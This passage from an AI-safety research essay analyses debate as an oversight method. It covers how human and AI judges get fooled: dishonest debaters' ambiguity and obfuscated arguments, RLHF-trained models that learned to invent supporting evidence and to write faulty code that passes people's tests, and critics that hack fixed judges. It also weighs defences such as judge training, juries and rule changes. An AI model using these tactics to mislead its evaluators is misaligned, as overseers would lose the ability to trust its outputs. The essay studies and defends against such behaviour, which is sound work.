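½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

Switching tactics no longer helps the attacker. Against a frozen attacker that uses both tactics equally often, both plans would result in 30%, although their worst cases differ by 20 points.

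The even split is best here only because the tactics are equally strong. If jargon fooled 60% of untrained judges and false dilemmas fooled 40%, and each course still cut its tactic's success rate to 10%, developers should send 62.5% of the judges to the jargon course. Each tactic would then fool about 29% of all the judges.

### What the attacker must not know

The plan still works if the debater knows what both courses teach and how many judges took each one. It fails if the debater can tell which course a particular judge took, because it can then use the other tactic and win half the time. Training only on verdicts from a shuffled pool of judges doesn't reveal this. But judges may reveal which course they took through the questions they ask the debaters, such as one about a third option, or through earlier verdicts that the debater can look up.

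The calculation also assumes that the debater uses only one tactic per debate. If it uses both in one speech, and they work independently, a judge who has taken either course resists both with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The debater then wins 55% of the time, whether or not the developers assign the courses at random, compared with 75% against untrained judges.

Splitting the judges also works less well as the list of tactics grows. If there are ten equally strong tactics and each judge is trained against one, an attacker using any one tactic faces a judge trained against it only 10% of the time, and still succeeds 46% of the time. So the method is most useful when a few tactics cause most of the damage and developers know which ones. In debates that OpenAI researchers ran between people, the debaters kept coming up with tactics that nobody had listed.

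### Tricks and rule changes at OpenAI

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. Most were about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One person argued for the right answer and another for a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The early debates didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

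The team responded to each trick by changing the rules, and the dishonest debaters then found another. This table combines their account with a later one, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, from the end of 2020:

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
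| Used a phrase with more than one meaning | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate |
| Made true claims that gave a false impression together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Asked the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of its score |
| Built a long argument with a flaw that neither side could find | None |

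The second trick appeared partly because the first rule made debaters argue about one short claim, so a great deal depended on its exact wording. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the water spills only if the ice and air together displace more. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under challenge. The honest side could explain this, but not reliably within the 250-character limit.

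Questioning an earlier copy of the debater helps because the copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it must keep to one meaning or contradict itself. AI debaters are easy to copy, but human debaters had to imitate the procedure, for example by replaying the debate from an earlier point.

Barnes and colleagues changed the rules instead of training the judges, and they didn't publish success rates for each version, so we can't use their experience to estimate how much of a course's benefit an attacker would undo. But a few people looking for new tricks kept finding them for over a year. A course written in mid-2019 would have covered the evasions and missed nearly everything that came later.

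### When nobody can find the flaw

The last trick in the table is the obfuscated argument, in which only a few of the many steps are false and neither debater knows which.

In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but couldn't find the mistake.

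Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number has prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factors below X and none above it, so it has none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. A judge might see through this example, since factoring is well known to be hard. But for the physics questions the team was studying, Barnes and Christiano found they could build obfuscated arguments with no feature that reliably marked them as dishonest.

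Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, three of them false, and a judge checks 20 steps at random without making a mistake. The judge has about a 6% chance of finding a false step. Otherwise, it sees 20 correct steps, just as it would with a sound argument. If the judge started out thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, seeing 20 correct steps should lower its estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 48.5%.

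That judge already checks perfectly, so training has nothing left to improve. Training could teach judges to distrust long arguments, but honest arguments can be long too. The team wrote out two honest arguments, and each was less than half finished after around 30 steps. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. A judge who rejected every argument this long would be more suspicious but no better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

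### Attackers that practise on models of people

OpenAI's debaters were people, who could try only a few ideas a day. An AI attacker can practise on a model of human judges instead. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, a 2020 paper by Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan, was an early demonstration of this method. The researchers used neural networks that imitate human choices to create automated opponents, which then steered real people towards particular behaviour. The opponents worked in three kinds of simple laboratory task: choosing between actions, holding back a response, and dealing with another person. Nobody had to evaluate an argument, so the paper is better evidence for the method of attack than for how well it would work in debate.

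*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) came closer to debate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers trained small models on reading comprehension and programming, using automatic stand-ins for human raters. One stand-in imitated verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, another imitated the preferences of chatbot users, and a third, used for programming, ran two simple tests like those people had written in a pilot study.

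The team then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models' training, but the outputs were barely more correct:

| Task and stand-in | Human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
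|---|---|---|
| Reading, Khan and colleagues' verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a different mix of questions. Nobody had told the models to mislead, but on reading questions they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and on programming tasks they learned to write faulty code that passed the tests people tend to run.

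The models are now very old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current ones. The transfer from stand-ins to people is more lasting evidence. The models learned what would get past the stand-ins, and much of it also worked on people they had never encountered. But those people had seen only a few warm-up examples and heard no opponent, so the experiment shows how much an adaptive attacker can gain against untrained judges. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether a training course would have reduced the damage.

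### Better AI judges keep some of their lead

With AI judges, researchers can afford to let an attacker adapt for thousands of verdicts and see what remains of a better judge's advantage. Wang trained small models on school arithmetic against judges of several sizes. These are the results for the smaller of the two models, which has half a billion parameters, against three judges from the same family:

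| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | All answers accepted, before → after | Model's true accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Before training, the largest judge accepted 29 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the smallest. After the attacker adapted, the difference was 52 points. The middle judge kept 13 points of its original 18-point advantage over the smallest. In two other families, the larger judge kept about 15 of 17 points in one and 10 of 16 in the other. Adaptation made every judge much worse, but the larger judges still accepted fewer wrong answers than the smaller ones.

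This is encouraging for training judges, but an important caveat is that these judges were better because they were larger, not because of training to resist manipulative arguments. A larger model may be better at everything, while such training might fix two weaknesses and leave the others.

Wang investigated whether a judge's own ability or the gap between its ability and the attacker's determines how badly it fails. Training a judge should have lasting value if its own ability matters most, but if the gap does, judges have to keep improving as debaters do. Wang compared pairs in which the better judge also faced the more capable model. In one pair, the weaker judge should have lasted at least as long as the better one if the gap mattered most, but it failed 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner, depending on the threshold. However, Wang had only twelve combinations of model and judge, too few to formally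 separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged.

Wang also discusses studies of AI judges trained for the job, which had mixed results. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), researchers hardened a judge against short strings of text that flipped its verdicts, and sudden rises in false approvals disappeared when a model trained against that judge. But Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models could still exploit more accurate checkers of mathematical answers, especially checkers that had received extra training. The hardened judge may have held up better because a short string is a narrower target than a false argument in fluent prose, which can take many more forms.

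### Judges with the same weaknesses

Randomly assigning judges to different training courses helps only if each group resists the arguments that fool the other. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that AI judges would. A small model answered arithmetic questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those judgements. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

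The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. Zhou assembled a panel of models from three developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 55% after. Training the model against a panel from the start didn't solve the problem either. People who have taken different courses may likewise share many weaknesses, since no course covers everything.

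Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right 84% of the time, and the judge's approval rate exceeded the model's accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Judge hacking therefore does most harm where the model is often wrong, because the judge then sees more wrong answers that it could approve.

One defence still worked after the attacker adapted. It made the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge then accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was instructed to recompute the answer. The rate stayed at zero when Zhou used that judge to train the model. This defence changes the judge's procedure rather than teaching it anything, but people can learn procedures too.

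Having the judge solve the problem independently and accept only matching answers works only if the judge can solve it. Zhou proves that such a judge will accept wrong answers no more often than it gets those questions wrong itself. For these arithmetic questions, that limit was about 7%. Carro and colleagues' human judges were wrong more than half the time before they heard the debate, so their limit would be far too high to be useful.

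### An opponent that adapts as well

Zhou and Wang left out debate's main protection, an opposing critic. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to attack each solution, alongside the solver, while keeping the judge fixed. Without the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the rewards it got from the judge kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed roughly there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

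The two-point gain is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't decline, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Kenton and colleagues also saw no sign of old tricks returning as the solver or critic forgot how to answer them. The solver and critic both seem to have stopped improving before they were halfway through training.

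The critic became the main source of judge hacking. In trial runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every exchange, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. In their commentary on the work, they suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else restrains it. They also worry that the word limit may have kept the critic from explaining some real errors.

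They contrast their results with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. There too, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh and baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver apparently still received more reward for correct solutions than for incorrect ones. A judge can therefore get worse while the debaters' answers improve, at least for a time, so the judge's error rate alone doesn't fully measure whether training has worked.

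It isn't clear how much the critic's own adaptation contributes. In 2026 experiments that involved no training, Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then simulated an attacker that picks the versions the judge likes best. On programming and formal proofs, picking the most persuasive solution lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but also picking the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic.

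The two findings may be compatible. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies mild pressure compared with a full training run, and an ordinary critic may be able to answer the tricks that turn up. Arcadia Alignment makes the same point, and its sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

### Will the judge listen to the opponent?

The opponent protects the judge only if it notices the flaw and the judge believes the opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of critics and judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and had no effect in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead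 of merely summarising them.

Kenton and colleagues ran a side experiment on the second condition. They used the true answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but it was slow to get better at persuading the judge. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

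This suggests that a course should instead teach judges to check the particular flaw that the opponent points out. Lessons about false dilemmas or jargon have to change when the attacker changes tactics, but this skill would apply to new tactics too, provided the opponent can find the flaw. The course should also teach judges to reject baseless objections, since Kenton's critic exploited a judge that took criticism too seriously. No one has tested whether human judges can learn these skills well enough to make an adaptive attacker less successful.

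### Are the remaining tactics weaker?

As in the ten-tactic example, a course on the strongest tactic can lower the worst case even if the attacker switches tactics immediately. The size of the drop depends on how often the next-best tactic works. If jargon fools judges 50% of the time and the next-best tactic fools them 48% of the time, a course that stops judges from being fooled by jargon lowers the worst case by only two percentage points.

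Nobody knows how sharply people's susceptibility drops from the most effective tactic to the less effective ones. Liu and colleagues' estimates for the four tactics in their detective stories were too close together and too imprecise to show that people are far more susceptible to one than to the others.

The remaining tactics may still take the attacker more effort. An obfuscated argument takes planning, whereas an evasive answer takes seconds to write. The extra effort would slow a human liar considerably but an AI debater much less, because once training has found the tactic, the debater can use it in every debate.

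### What repeated retraining costs

Developers can respond to a new tactic by training judges again. How well this works depends on whether they can retrain judges faster than the attacker finds new tactics. Suppose judges take a monthly course that cuts the current tactic's success rate from 50% to 10%, and the attacker needs a week to find another that works as well as the old one did before the course. The attacker succeeds 10% of the time for one week and 50% for the other three, or 40% on average. If it needed a full month, its success rate would never rise above 10%.

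Judges also have to retain earlier lessons as they learn new ones. If they forget how to spot false dilemmas while they study jargon, the attacker only has to alternate between the two. Maertens and colleagues found that the benefits of a single lesson fade within weeks, so each new course would need to include some review of the earlier ones and would be longer than the last.

By a rough calculation, one round with human judges might cost nearly $12,000. To find the new weakness, developers test 50 candidate arguments on 20 practice judges each. Twenty working judges then take a two-hour refresher. To detect a ten-point fall in errors, the developers need about 385 verdicts from trained judges and as many from untrained ones. At ten minutes per verdict, the round takes about 335 hours, paid at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues used. It would cost more in practice, because hundreds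 of verdicts from a handful of judges provide less information than the same number from different people.

A large AI developer could easily afford that, but may not have the time. In Wang's experiments, the models needed about 800 to 3,200 judged answers before the judge approved 30% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. At ten minutes per answer, people would take roughly 140 to 530 hours to judge that many. If human judges were as easy to exploit as these small AI judges, which they may not be, developers would spend about as much time retraining them as using them.

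A model that predicts human verdicts would probably do most of the judging, and an attacker could get through 3,200 answers very quickly. Each round of retraining would then involve teaching the people, collecting their new verdicts and training the model again. Some future tasks may be too long for people to judge quickly. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They expect debate to hold up better than repeated updates to the judge as AI systems become more capable.

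### Attackers retrained against trained people

None of the human experiments described so far trained a group of judges, let an attacker search again for arguments that work on them, and then measured how often the attacker won. Michael and colleagues came closest, because their review sessions taught the liars as well as the judges, but no untrained judges faced the same increasingly experienced liars.

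Wen and colleagues' method would be a practical starting point for a proper test. Their human evaluations took about 150 hours. Researchers could give half the evaluators a course, build one stand-in from the trained half's verdicts and another from the untrained half's, and train a model against each. They would then test the first model on new people who had taken the course and the second on new people who had not. This would cover the half of the four-group experiment that uses re-optimised attackers, but detecting a ten-point difference would take several hundred evaluators instead of 45.

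## Is it better to train the judge or to change the debate?

Developers could also accept that judges will make mistakes and design debates so that those mistakes rarely decide the outcome. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, argued for this in a May 2025 post on UK AISI's work.

### Rules that allow for human error

Theorists treat debate as a shortcut for a much longer procedure, in which someone would break a question into all its parts, ask a person about each of the smallest parts and combine the answers. That would take too much work, so two debaters argue over which part is wrong and a person judges only that part. The shortcut is safe only if the full procedure is safe. If people are systematically wrong about some of the small questions, the full procedure may give a dangerous answer, and a well-run debate will give the same answer.

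Irving thinks it is unrealistic to require the full procedure to be safe no matter what mistakes people make. The post instead assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. The aim is to find rules that give safe answers whenever this assumption holds.

Irving suggests a rule under which one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob first chooses a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, on which to overrule the human judge. If people are wrong about 1% of questions and Alice's false claim depends on one of those mistakes, Bob can include that question in his set and win. Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if any 1% of the human answers were wrong.

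There are far too many possible questions for Bob to write out the set. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate, asking the copy whether it would overrule the judge on a particular question, and resetting it after each reply. Developers can test the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't overrule the judge too often. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't found a way around that.

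The rule also defeats some honest arguments. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai imagines a judge who can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop. The answers that bear on any one program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule all of them. Even if Alice were right, she would then struggle to win unless she had a proof that didn't rely on the judge's answers.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and use those answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the rule starts to get in the way of useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much interference with useful work developers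 will tolerate, which may be well below the rate at which people make mistakes.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

Changing the debate's rules can help with obfuscated arguments, which defeat even a judge who makes no mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules for this, which Li and colleagues have since simplified. Both versions work only for arguments that are robust to small errors in their parts.

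In Li and colleagues' example, Alice says that most papers in a field, two thirds of them, support a statistical assumption. If at most half really do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those she counts as supportive. Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding a misdescribed paper by checking one of her supportive papers at random, and at least a 94% chance with ten independent checks.

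Now suppose Alice claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99. One misdescribed paper would overturn the majority, but a random check would find it only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, Bob can point out that the claim is too sensitive to single papers, and Alice loses. An honest debater with a true but fragile argument would also lose.

These rules require many more debates when the debaters have to divide the parts again. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each of five levels, his chance of following the lie all the way down is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,070 debates. That is still far fewer than the 99⁵ (over nine billion) small questions needed for a full check if each claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues prove that no rules can do substantially better if they treat the human judge as a black box that returns answers.

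### Three judges instead of one

Another change to the procedure is to have several people vote. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that a dishonest debater could win by steering towards a question that the judge systematically gets wrong. As Carro and colleagues report the argument, a diverse jury could reduce this risk, because a question that misleads one juror may not mislead the others. But if most jurors share the error, majority voting preserves it, and adding more jurors who share it doesn't help.

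Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict 30% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The jury's error rate is therefore 21.6%. If all three judges make identical mistakes, it stays at 30%. If they answer identically in half the debates and independently in the other half, it is 25.8%.

AI judges seem to make nearly the same mistakes as one another. *SLMJury* (2026) formed ten three-member juries from five of the best small language models it tested. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised model called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median answer of three large language models was the same wrong answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder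 Than You Think* suggests this may be because AI models often share training data and methods.

Juries of people look more promising. Van Dijk, Sonnemans and Bauw (2014), in *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, found that having more than one judge consider a criminal case was effective at reducing errors.

Even a jury with fully independent errors has a serious weakness against an attacker. Voting helps only with arguments that fool fewer than half the judges:

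| Chance that the argument fools one judge | Chance that it fools a majority of three | Chance that it fools a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

In the earlier example with ten tactics, a jury of nine untrained judges would cut average error from 42% to 31% but raise error on jargon, the worst case, from 60% to 73%.

If an argument fools nearly everyone, the verdict will usually be unanimous. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. In Dewan's model, this rule is the best defence against someone who can take control of the judges, because controlled judges agree too readily. Debate judges may also agree because a question is easy, so developers shouldn't reverse unanimous verdicts, but they could recheck those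 on questions they expected to be hard.

### Did voting help people?

Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas in five experiments with 507 people. Some judged alone. Others read a debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Still others discussed it with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers. The researchers also combined individual verdicts by vote, counting everyone equally or giving more weight to confident judges.

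| Procedure | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant in the first three rows. Discussion did not significantly change people's accuracy, with or without the AI models.

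Accuracy under weighted voting rose by almost 20 points, but most of that came from the debate, since the figure before the debate is also the result of a vote. The voters were the people who judged alone and those in the all-human discussions, who were individually right about 61% of the time after the debate. Compared with that, majority voting added only one or two points and confidence-weighted voting about four. Weighted voting was right in just two more of the 72 groups than majority voting. Juries may well help more than this, but the experiment was too small to show it.

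Weighting by confidence worked because confident people were right more often. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were 74% accurate. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts. But in Liu and colleagues' detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If a debater learns to make people wrong and confident, weighting by confidence gives more influence to the people the debater has fooled.

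In another experiment, people read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before. The debate may have corrected their broader belief about the topic, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

### Conformity among AI judges

AI judges benefited much less from debate. In the main panel experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed each judge to hold a true or false belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading the debate strengthened the belief each judge started with. Accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges with a true belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with a false one.

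When the three copies then discussed the question, they tended to follow the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Judges in the minority were no more likely to keep their answer when it was right. Without a consensus rule, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest this could challenge the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The result is weak evidence about judges in general, because these models were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if they heard good reasons.

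Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven judges with different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This time, minority judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%). The researchers varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which of the two helped. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels. Using seven judges instead of three made no significant difference in any set-up they compared.

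Carro and colleagues say their results concern average-case performance. Their debaters argued for fixed statements the researchers assigned, whereas a trained attacker could search for the claims a particular jury is most likely to get wrong.

### Someone still has to judge the last step

The strongest reason to train judges is that all of these designs depend on them. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob may trace Alice's lie perfectly to one small claim, but a person must then decide whether that claim is true. If Alice can persuade that person with jargon, the rest of the procedure is wasted.

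Training could also help more of Alice's honest arguments survive Irving's rule. If a course cut the share of questions that people get wrong from 2% to 1%, Bob would need to overrule only half as many answers. Irving counts judge training as part of the full procedure that theorists assume to be safe.

Juries and training can also strengthen each other. If a course cuts the best tactic's success rate against a single judge from 60% to 40%, the tactic's chance of fooling a majority of nine independent judges falls from 73% to 27%. Developers can also create some of the diversity that juries need by sending judges to different courses, rather than hoping that people from different backgrounds will have different weaknesses.

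Neither training nor juries can prevent some wrong verdicts. When Khan and colleagues classified the mistakes in their debates, they found that the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25% of the wrong verdicts. Training might prevent some of those. But poor quotations from the honest debater were a far more common cause, and in 26% of the wrong verdicts the honest debater hadn't answered the opponent properly. Even a well-trained judge can't see a quotation that neither debater used. Preventing those errors would take better honest debaters, or rules that make it easier to bring out missing evidence.

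### Costs and weaknesses

Buhl and colleagues propose working on both sides, with better tools and a suitable number and mix of judges, as well as better rules. The options have different costs and fail in different ways:

| | Training | Juries | Rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Repeated courses and tests | Extra people for every verdict | Design work, more debates and some lost honest arguments |
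| Errors it can reduce | Falling for known tactics, carelessness, ignoring a good rebuttal | Random mistakes and weaknesses that only a minority shares | Evasion, ambiguity, and fragile or obfuscated arguments |
| Errors it leaves | Flaws that nobody points out | Mistakes that most jurors share | Mistakes about the final small question |
| An adaptive attacker's best response | Switch to a tactic the course didn't teach | Find an argument that fools most jurors | Steer towards final questions that people get wrong |

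Whether training or a jury is cheaper depends mainly on the number of verdicts. Adding two judges to each of 1,000 ten-minute debates takes about 333 hours, or nearly $11,700 at $35 an hour, which is about the same as the earlier estimate for one round of retraining. Training is therefore cheaper than a jury of three if a developer needs far more than 1,000 human verdicts between rounds, and more expensive if it needs only a hundred.

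Rule changes vary too much for a single estimate of the work they require. Li and colleagues' rules could require thousands of debates to settle one question, but simpler changes may add very little work. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in tests with AI judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals made almost no difference.

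Rule changes offer the best protection against an attacker that adapts, provided their assumptions hold. Li and colleagues' proof covers every strategy a dishonest debater might use before the last claim reaches a person, including strategies that no course could teach judges about because nobody has thought of them.

Developers should settle the debate rules before they write the judges' training course, because the rules determine which questions the judge must decide and which tricks still work. Barnes and colleagues found that their rule against evasive answers made ambiguous wording more useful to dishonest debaters. A course designed for the old rules could spend most of its time on tricks that the new rules block.
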